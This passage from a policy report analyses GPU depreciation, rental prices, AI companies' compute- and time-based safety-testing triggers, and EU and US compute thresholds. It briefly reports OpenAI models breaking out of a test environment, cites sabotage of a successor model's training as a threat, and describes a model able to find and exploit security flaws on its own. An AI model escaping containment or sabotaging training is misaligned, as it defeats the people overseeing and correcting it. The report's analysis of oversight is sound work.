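| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 3–4 years by 2023 |
| Google | 6 years | Raised from 3–4 years by 2023 |

Amazon's explanation supports Burry's case. In a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, the company attributed the shorter useful lives to faster technological development, especially in AI. The change cut its net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Meta lengthened useful lives instead, which Hudson Labs found in Meta's filings had reduced its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. By May 2026 Meta had also extended the useful lives of some servers to seven years, but Calcalist reported that these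 were not AI servers.

Nvidia, which sells the chips whose value is in dispute, sent analysts a seven-page memo that named Burry and disputed his claims. He replied that he stood by his analysis, according to SemiWiki. The National Law Review reported Nvidia's position that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last and stay in use. Colette Kress, then finance chief, told investors that A100s shipped six years earlier were still "running at full utilization", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. She slightly overstated their age, since the A100 had launched less than six years earlier, in 2020.

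The charge of fraud is the weakest part of Burry's case. *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025) explains that under US accounting rules, each company estimates the useful life of its own chips. These estimates can differ because a chip that trains models around the clock may wear out faster than one used to answer users' queries. If a company changes its estimate because of new evidence, the change applies from then on, and the earlier estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable when the company made it.

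Usvyatsky's own criticism is more persuasive. Companies extended these lives when their data centres held mostly ordinary processors, then kept the same assumption as GPUs filled the data centres. Usvyatsky expects companies that use six years to follow Amazon in cutting to five. theCUBE Research also expects Nvidia's faster releases to shorten six years to about five.

### Whether old chips still work and still pay

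Physical wear is not the main limit on how long AI chips stay in use. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that cloud companies retired working Nvidia K80s after about seven years, V100s after eight and P100s after nine. One US computing centre replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. These rates come from just six replacements, so the H100 figure in particular is rough.

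People often quote a much higher failure rate of 9% a year for the H100. This figure counts every stop in Meta's Llama 3.1 training run that a faulty GPU or its memory caused. Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only a reset and a restart. Such faults can ruin a week of training without shortening a chip's life.

A chip that still works can be a bad investment. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) separates several questions that the public argument treats as one, including whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years and whether the chips earn more than it costs to finance them. The fact that old chips still run doesn't answer either question. Fortune (April 2026) described a strict test, under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. A chip can fail that test while its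 owner still makes money by running it, because the owner has already paid for the chip and now only needs revenue to exceed running costs.

Straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, can mislead even when the assumed life is correct. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early. If a chip's income fell by 30% a year, for example, it would earn about three quarters of its six-year total in the first three years, but straight-line depreciation would charge only half its cost in that time. Burry could therefore be right that current profits are too high even if he is wrong about when the chips stop being useful.

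Rental prices are the best outside evidence, since customers pay them for chips they could do without. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, the firm reported that the price of renting an H100 for a year had risen by 40%. The H100 was then about four years old, and Burry's argument would have led one to expect a steep fall. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the hourly prices that cloud providers post for chips of different ages:

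| GPUs released | Median price, October 2024 | Median price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The price of the middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, rose slightly over two years, while the price of the oldest group fell by 40%. The mix of providers and models changes from month to month, which may be why the oldest chips appear more expensive than the middle group in 2024. These are list prices, and large customers usually negotiate.

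The rise in 2026 came during a shortage, so it doesn't prove that chips will hold their value when supply catches up. Supply may have started to catch up already. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess. Still, the prices and retirement ages are hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years. Five years looks more reasonable for AI servers, with more of the cost charged in the early years.

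### Microsoft's decision to spread out its purchases

Microsoft is the clearest case of obsolescence changing a construction schedule. In the second half of 2024, it gave up several data centre sites it had planned to lease. SemiAnalysis later cut its forecast for the company's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive said he preferred to spread construction over 2027 and 2028 so that Microsoft would always own a mixture of hardware generations. He had not wanted to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Nvidia had started releasing new hardware faster, and he expected Rubin and Rubin Ultra racks to need very different power and cooling. A company that built everything at once could end up with buildings that suited only one generation.

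Microsoft was cautious partly because of obsolescence, but it also wanted sites closer to its customers, more capacity outside the United States and less dependence on OpenAI as a tenant. Its caution slowed its own growth more than the industry's, because Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over some of the sites it had dropped. OpenAI could also get new capacity from Oracle, as it did at Abilene.

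Spreading out chip purchases also makes the arrival of any one generation less important. A company that adds some new chips every few months has no single date when its computing power jumps, so outsiders have fewer clear dates to plan an audit around.

According to Rajgopal, Nadella argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Microsoft planned to extend the accounting life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years. Twenty-five years is long enough for five successive sets of chips with five-year lives, if the buildings can power and cool them.

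### The cost of an idle site

Owners lose money every day that new chips stand unused. A data centre with one gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware would cost up to $47 billion, according to Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) takes the figure from a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times. The total includes about $32 billion for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Morgan Stanley's separate estimate of around $8 million per rack suggests that the figure is about right, if slightly high.

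Written off over five years, $47 billion comes to about $26 million a day. Other assumptions change the result:

| Accounting assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Everything over 6 years | $21 million |
| Everything over 5 years | $26 million |
| Racks over 5 years, the rest over 15 | $20 million |
| Racks over 3 years, the rest over 15 | $32 million |

Liu said yearly depreciation would be six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill. That is $21 million a day, the same as in the six-year case. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in late 2026. At $26 million a day, six weeks of complete idleness would cost about $1.1 billion.

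An idle site costs its owner the income the chips could have earned. Depreciation is only a rough measure of that loss, because the owner has already paid for the chips. The site would hold about 256,000 GPUs, which would bring in $33 million a day at Sarı's median price for the newest group, or about $30 million after electricity. Rubin chips might rent for more, but a customer renting the whole site would get a discount.

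However, a pause in training seldom leaves a site idle, because the company can use the chips to serve customers, generate training data or run experiments. The pause then costs only the difference in value between training and that other work. The difference may have been small during the shortage of spring 2026, when customers were waiting for capacity. If servers are now going unsold, as The Information reported, a pause costs more because the other work is worth less.

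Reserving 5% of a gigawatt site for safety research all year would take up as much computing as stopping the whole site for 18 days. At the same daily figure, it would cost about $470 million in depreciation. The reserved share would be much easier to schedule than a stoppage, because researchers would not have to guess when the next training run will begin.

### Who gets the older chips

When new chips arrive, developers seem to use their old ones mostly to serve paying customers rather than passing them on to safety researchers, who would benefit from them. Nadella described using Microsoft's newest sites for training first, then for generating data and serving users. SiliconANGLE's analysts expected the same shift from training to inference when they rejected the idea that chips stay useful for only two to three years.

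Contracts for old hardware support this. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed customers for A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* in Tom's Hardware. SpaceXAI's chips were not yet old when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, less than two years after the site opened.

Low running costs make this likely to continue. By Liu's figures, electricity is only about a seventh of the combined yearly cost of power and depreciation. Once an owner has paid for its chips, it can charge much less than it first needed to and still profit from running them. The main reason to remove them is to free up power for more efficient chips. But many older buildings can't cool the newest racks, so the old chips there have little competition for the space.

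Open-weight models add to the demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven of them with eight closed models in September 2026. The cheapest suitable open model completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of comparable capability. Ornn concluded that demand for open models can extend the useful life of older GPUs. Independent safety researchers also rely on these models because they can examine the parameters directly, and therefore compete with commercial users for the same chips.

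A 40% rise in rental prices cuts the hours a fixed research grant can buy by 29%. A well-funded team can still afford older chips. At list prices, renting 1,000 GPUs from Sarı's middle group for 90 days would cost about $3.5 million, compared with nearly $12 million for GPUs from the newest group.

However, cheap chips don't give outsiders access to closed models. Auditors who want to test an unreleased model usually have to run it on the developer's own systems, where they compete for computing time with the company's products and its next training run. Whenever a developer moves training to a new cluster, it could reserve the old one for audits, but it would lose the income from renting it out.

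## Company safety rules triggered by compute or elapsed time

A developer can decide in advance to run new safety tests after a certain increase in computing power or a certain number of months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted compute-based rules in 2023 and 2024. All three have since dropped them and now test mainly before releasing a model or after they begin using a much more capable one internally. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

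### The first triggers

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 it replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

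OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework (2023) set a tighter trigger. The company would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It could release a model only if the model scored "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower.

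Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which set out its aim of testing after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google estimated that a sixfold rise would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The essay *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* noted that this was an aim and not a commitment to test on that schedule.

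The testing intervals make sense only together with a safety buffer. Google planned to design warning tests that a model would trigger while it was still a sixfold rise in compute away from a dangerous capability. Because Google's testing interval was also sixfold, a model just below the warning level at one test could reach the danger point by the next. Anthropic combined a sixfold buffer with a fourfold interval, which left a 1.5-fold margin.

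The buffer was hard to establish in practice. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of the policy that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so the company relied on rough forecasts and on how earlier models had improved.

### How often the triggers would fire

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rule triggered by each m-fold increase applies every 12 × ln(m) / ln(g) months. With tenfold annual growth, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a twofold increase about three and a half.

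| Growth per year | Twofold trigger (OpenAI) | Fourfold trigger (Anthropic) | Sixfold trigger (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 15.5 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

The last row comes from a footnote in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic's example of normal progress is ninefold growth a year, which combines a threefold increase in compute with a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency. If AI doubled the rate of progress, two years of growth would happen in one, for an 81-fold increase.

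At tenfold growth, Anthropic's six-month rule and Google's three-month rule would have triggered tests before their compute rules did. Elapsed time would have determined most test dates, so outside evaluators could have planned for them.

However, compute jumps when a company moves to a new cluster. Suppose a company trained its last model with 10²⁶ FLOP and trains the next with 10²⁷ FLOP on a site as large as all eight buildings at Abilene. At 40% utilisation, the new run takes about 28 days. The table shows when the run would pass each trigger, assuming no improvement in algorithms.

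| Days into the run | Compute relative to the last model | Trigger passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2-fold | OpenAI's |
| 11 | 4-fold | OpenAI's again, and Anthropic's |
| 17 | 6-fold | Google's |
| 23 | 8-fold | OpenAI's a third time |
| 28 | 10-fold | None (the run ends) |

Better algorithms would bring all of these dates forward. A thorough evaluation takes weeks, so the company would have to either pause an expensive cluster several times or continue training and get each result after the model had changed. A copy of the model saved mid-run also has not been through post-training, so it may look weaker than the finished model will be.

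If a company doesn't test during training, a tenfold jump in compute could take a model from just below the warning level past the danger point before anyone tests it, because the buffer between the two is only sixfold. The buffer is therefore least reliable when new hardware makes the largest jumps possible.

### Why compute became a poor trigger

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a trigger based on raw training compute, the measure that legal thresholds use, would have missed GPT-5.

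A trigger based on effective compute depends on how the company measures it. Google defined effective compute through scaling laws that combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. Those laws mostly describe pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. A trigger that estimated effective compute from loss might therefore not have fired when reasoning models arrived, even though they brought large gains in mathematics and coding.

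The time triggers failed for a different reason. Anthropic found that a three-month interval led its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It finished one round three days late and said the extra time had produced better evaluations. It lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic also found that capability thresholds were ambiguous. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory study, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Some of the most informative tests take longer than a model generation, which is a serious problem for any attempt to fit safety work between models.

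### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic now follows version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on 2 December. It has replaced the fourfold trigger with three duties:

- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and the riskier internal ones.
- When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks.
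- When it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

The first duty follows the calendar, so outsiders can predict its timing to within about three months. Anthropic's own judgment triggers the other two. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, by which time staff may have been using the model for weeks.

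Google dropped its sixfold rule in version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025). Google DeepMind wrote there that it would "regularly" test its most powerful models and any others that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

The 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Google assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. For later versions of the same model, Google checks after post-training whether capabilities have risen enough to require another full assessment. It may test more often if progress is faster than the safety buffer allows for. Rijo notes that versions count as one model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run.

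That definition still ties assessments weakly to hardware, because a new pretraining run produces a new model, which needs a full assessment. But the assessment is due by the release date, which Google chooses. Google can also skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the twofold trigger in its 2023 draft, which had tied testing to the growth of its models, and adapted its testing to its release schedule instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with faster releases.

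OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and worrying results from its next model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

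All three companies now take account of their competitors. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Google considers whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but frontier developers are rarely that far ahead.

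These clauses make the rules harder to use for forecasting, because an outsider who knows a company's cluster and policy would also have to predict what its rivals will release.

Opinions differ on whether the new rules are weaker. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It describes the new reports' transparency as valuable, though the reports still depend largely on Anthropic's own account. The new rules are less useful for scheduling, because "significantly more capable" is much more open to dispute than the old fourfold rule. That rule was crude, but an auditor with access to a company's training records could have checked whether it had been triggered.

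### Testing times from GPT-4 to Astra

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. People have judged later releases against that period.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

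In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

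A company with enough chips can run ten thousand automated test questions in an afternoon, and new hardware makes that faster still. But it can't do the same for a biologist's laboratory trial, or for a skilled tester who may need weeks to find an unexpected weakness. Shorter testing is therefore a real loss if it leaves out this slower work.

The newspaper's figures also describe the worst-treated testers. METR had about three weeks with o3 and four weeks with GPT-5 before their releases.

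| Model | Release | Testing time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI's safety work as a whole |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 1 week | OpenAI's main safety tests |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under 1 week to 3 weeks | Access for different testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 4 weeks | METR's access |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early November 2026 | At least 25 days | From OpenAI's first public warning to its finding |

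The rows measure different things, so they don't form a proper trend, but they show that nobody outside the companies has recently had close to six months.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached that conclusion. It also paused some frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

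On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and it needed stronger safeguards before release.

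So a test result interrupted training and added work before the launch. Nobody could have predicted those weeks from a chip roadmap, and even the company could not have scheduled them in July.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave only restricted access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A restricted release can allow time for testing without delaying every customer, though some people are already using the model during the tests.

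### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

Safety researchers need chips as well as time. In July 2023 OpenAI founded its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, even though the requests were for well below 20%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after founding it.

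The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's actual share of the company's compute was between 1% and 2%, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

New clusters should have made OpenAI's pledge easier to keep, because it was for a fixed amount, a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, it would have had more than ten times as much by July 2026, and the pledged amount would have been less than 2% of its total.

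The team did not last long enough to test this. It broke up in May 2024, around the time OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 at the new site in Goodyear. Later events give little reason to think the new chips would have gone to safety research. OpenAI was still short of GPUs when it launched GPT-4.5, and each new cluster seems to bring enough new demand to fill it.

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI has divided its computing since then. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is separate from research, added about 20% in computing overhead. This probably means 20% on top of the work being monitored, so it could be a much smaller share of the company's total. Still, OpenAI seems more willing to provide computing for safeguards it considers necessary for running its models than for researchers who want to study a future safety problem.

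A pledge would be easier to enforce if it covered a stated share of current capacity, included some of the newest chips, and came with a figure published each year. The wording "compute secured to date" had none of these features. A share of current capacity would also grow automatically with each new cluster.

### Testing throughout development or in one fixed period

The case for testing throughout development is strongest for risks that begin inside the company. Long before any customer uses it, a model that writes its developer's code could sabotage the training of its successor. Anthropic's policy treats such sabotage as one of the main threats. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on review before internal deployment and on monitoring during training.

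Continuous testing also suits frequent releases. If OpenAI had held back each model from GPT-5 onwards for six months, it would have finished three or four newer models before releasing GPT-5. The company would have had a strong incentive to use them internally in the meantime, and the gap between what it had and what the public knew about would have grown.

But continuous testing has no natural point at which someone must decide whether to go ahead, and a company under pressure can easily call the latest results good enough. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month interval suggests that more frequent testing can also be shallower.

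A fixed period before release avoids some of this. Outside groups could book experts in advance, and a slow study could finish while its results still mattered. The period would also be harder to shorten under pressure, especially if every competitor had to wait equally long. In late 2026, Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which is long enough for automated tests and some expert probing but far too short for a laboratory trial.

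The fixed period's main weakness is that the right length varies. Two weeks may be more than enough for a minor update but much too short for the first model from a cluster ten times as large. Companies could scale the period to the increase in compute, which would give something like the old compute trigger a more useful role. A planned tenfold increase is a poor measure of danger, but the company knows about it months ahead, and it is a good reason to reserve evaluators early.

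The two approaches can be combined. A company could run quick automated tests throughout training, then give outsiders a fixed minimum period to evaluate the model before large-scale internal use, with more time before public release. Waiting would reduce the company's lead in using its own models for research, which is probably why voluntary rules rarely include such a period.

Outsiders still need a way to see whether internal testing takes place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators would know when a run started or a model entered internal use, without having to infer it from satellite images or chip sales.

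Companies can set calendar deadlines for safety work that doesn't depend on a particular model. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic did not tie the deadline, 1 January 2027, to a chip, a cluster or a launch. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by its own assessment.

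## Legal compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have dropped the compute triggers in their own safety rules, but lawmakers still use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, as did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

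| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP per model | Notice within two weeks, then risk assessment | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Public safety framework, reports on releases and internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Public safety framework, incident reports | Enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
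| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP per model, 10²⁰ FLOP per second per cluster | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

### When a developer must notify Brussels

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and could do harm on a large scale. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will.

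Because the duty to notify also applies once a company knows it will pass the threshold, it can take effect before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate their total compute before a large pretraining run, since they allocate it in advance. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total later looks likely to pass the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

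The company must believe its compute estimate is accurate to within 30%. The estimate covers pretraining, post-training and generating private synthetic data, including samples the company throws away. The company can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

A company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to comply while the Commission decides, and it can't base that argument on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

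The guidelines treat everything a company builds on one pretraining run as the same model, so a company could use post-training to release several much stronger versions after a single notification. The EU's notification requirement is tied to new base models, which can be much rarer than releases, as OpenAI's record shows.

### What the Code of Practice asks before and during training

Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to have a written framework for managing severe risks. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market.

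During development, the company runs quick tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can define these points by training compute, elapsed time, stage of development or several other measures. It must do a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. The Code allows a company to keep something like Anthropic's old fourfold trigger but does not require any particular number.

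The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This estimate may be more useful for scheduling than the compute threshold, because the company can draw on its own plans for clusters and training runs, which outsiders have to guess from satellite images.

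### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

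The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies that provide models with systemic risk got additional questions.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The official text of Article 52, consolidated in late July 2026, shows no amendment to the two-week duty.

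The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

Notifications also give the office little information about what happens inside a company. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, and a report of their training compute would not have helped anyone foresee it.

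### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a model if it intends to use that much compute. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

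The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another reasonable schedule. It does not require notice before a training run. Although compute determines which companies the law covers, the summaries are due on a calendar schedule that does not depend on when new chips are released.

Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. California must review its definitions every year from January 2027, so it will have to consider whether 10²⁶ is still the right threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

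New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the two now have the same compute and revenue thresholds. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

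Congress could override all three. A House draft from June, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a Senate draft from September would both displace state AI laws. The Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Duties on models and duties on clusters

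Executive Order 14110 set one reporting threshold for models and another for computing clusters. Companies had to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners had to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with a fast internal network and a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

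At 16-bit precision, that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, the number in the first phase of Colossus 1, or 40,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. The order did not specify a precision, so an owner who counted faster 8-bit operations would have reached the threshold with about half as many chips.

A duty to report a cluster can begin before anyone has planned a model for it, and it applies to whoever owns the hardware. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported the chips and OpenAI would have reported the training. Officials would have learned from the cluster report that a very large training run would soon be possible, but not whether the chips would be used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

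A duty to report a model applies wherever the model is trained. If a developer spreads training over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, each site could be below the cluster threshold, but the model duty would still apply. That duty gives officials no information about computing power that a company has installed but not yet used for training. The two duties work best together because officials get longer notice from the cluster report and learn what the cluster is for from the model report.

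In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter and to include activities that companies planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. Six months is much more notice than the EU's guidelines guarantee. Companies could usually give that much notice because they have to order chips and design large training runs well in advance.

### How quickly new clusters cross a threshold

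The EU's guidelines include the usual formula for training compute, which the table applies to 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Nvidia advertises a 3.5-fold gain in training speed from Blackwell to Rubin (its fivefold figure is for inference), but the real gain may be closer to twofold for some work.

| Chip | FLOP per second per chip | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 days | 29 days |
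| Blackwell | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| Rubin, if twice as fast as Blackwell | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| Rubin, if 3.5 times as fast | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ | 8 hours | 3.3 days |

Part of the speed-up comes from less precise arithmetic. The EU counts every operation equally, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to a model's compute total as a 16-bit one. A company that switches to lower precision may therefore cross the threshold sooner without training a better model.

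A model would cross 10²⁶ operations a month after training starts on H100s, but in less than two weeks on Blackwell and perhaps only a few days on Rubin, which gives less warning to a regulator who waits for the crossing. However, developers often use faster chips to train a bigger model over the same two to four months. The model then crosses the threshold earlier in the run, with plenty of time left before training ends. The loss of warning is most serious for models not far above the threshold, which a company can now finish in days.

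The EU's two-week deadline can fail if a company completes its estimate the day before it starts a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −1 | The company estimates its training compute |
| 0 | Pretraining starts |
| 1.2 | The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12 | Pretraining ends |
| 13 | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 41 | Last day to confirm a safety framework under the Code |

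The notification could arrive after pretraining has ended, too late for the Commission to discuss tests during pretraining. Article 52 does require notification "without delay", and the company would still have to finish its full assessment before selling the model in Europe.

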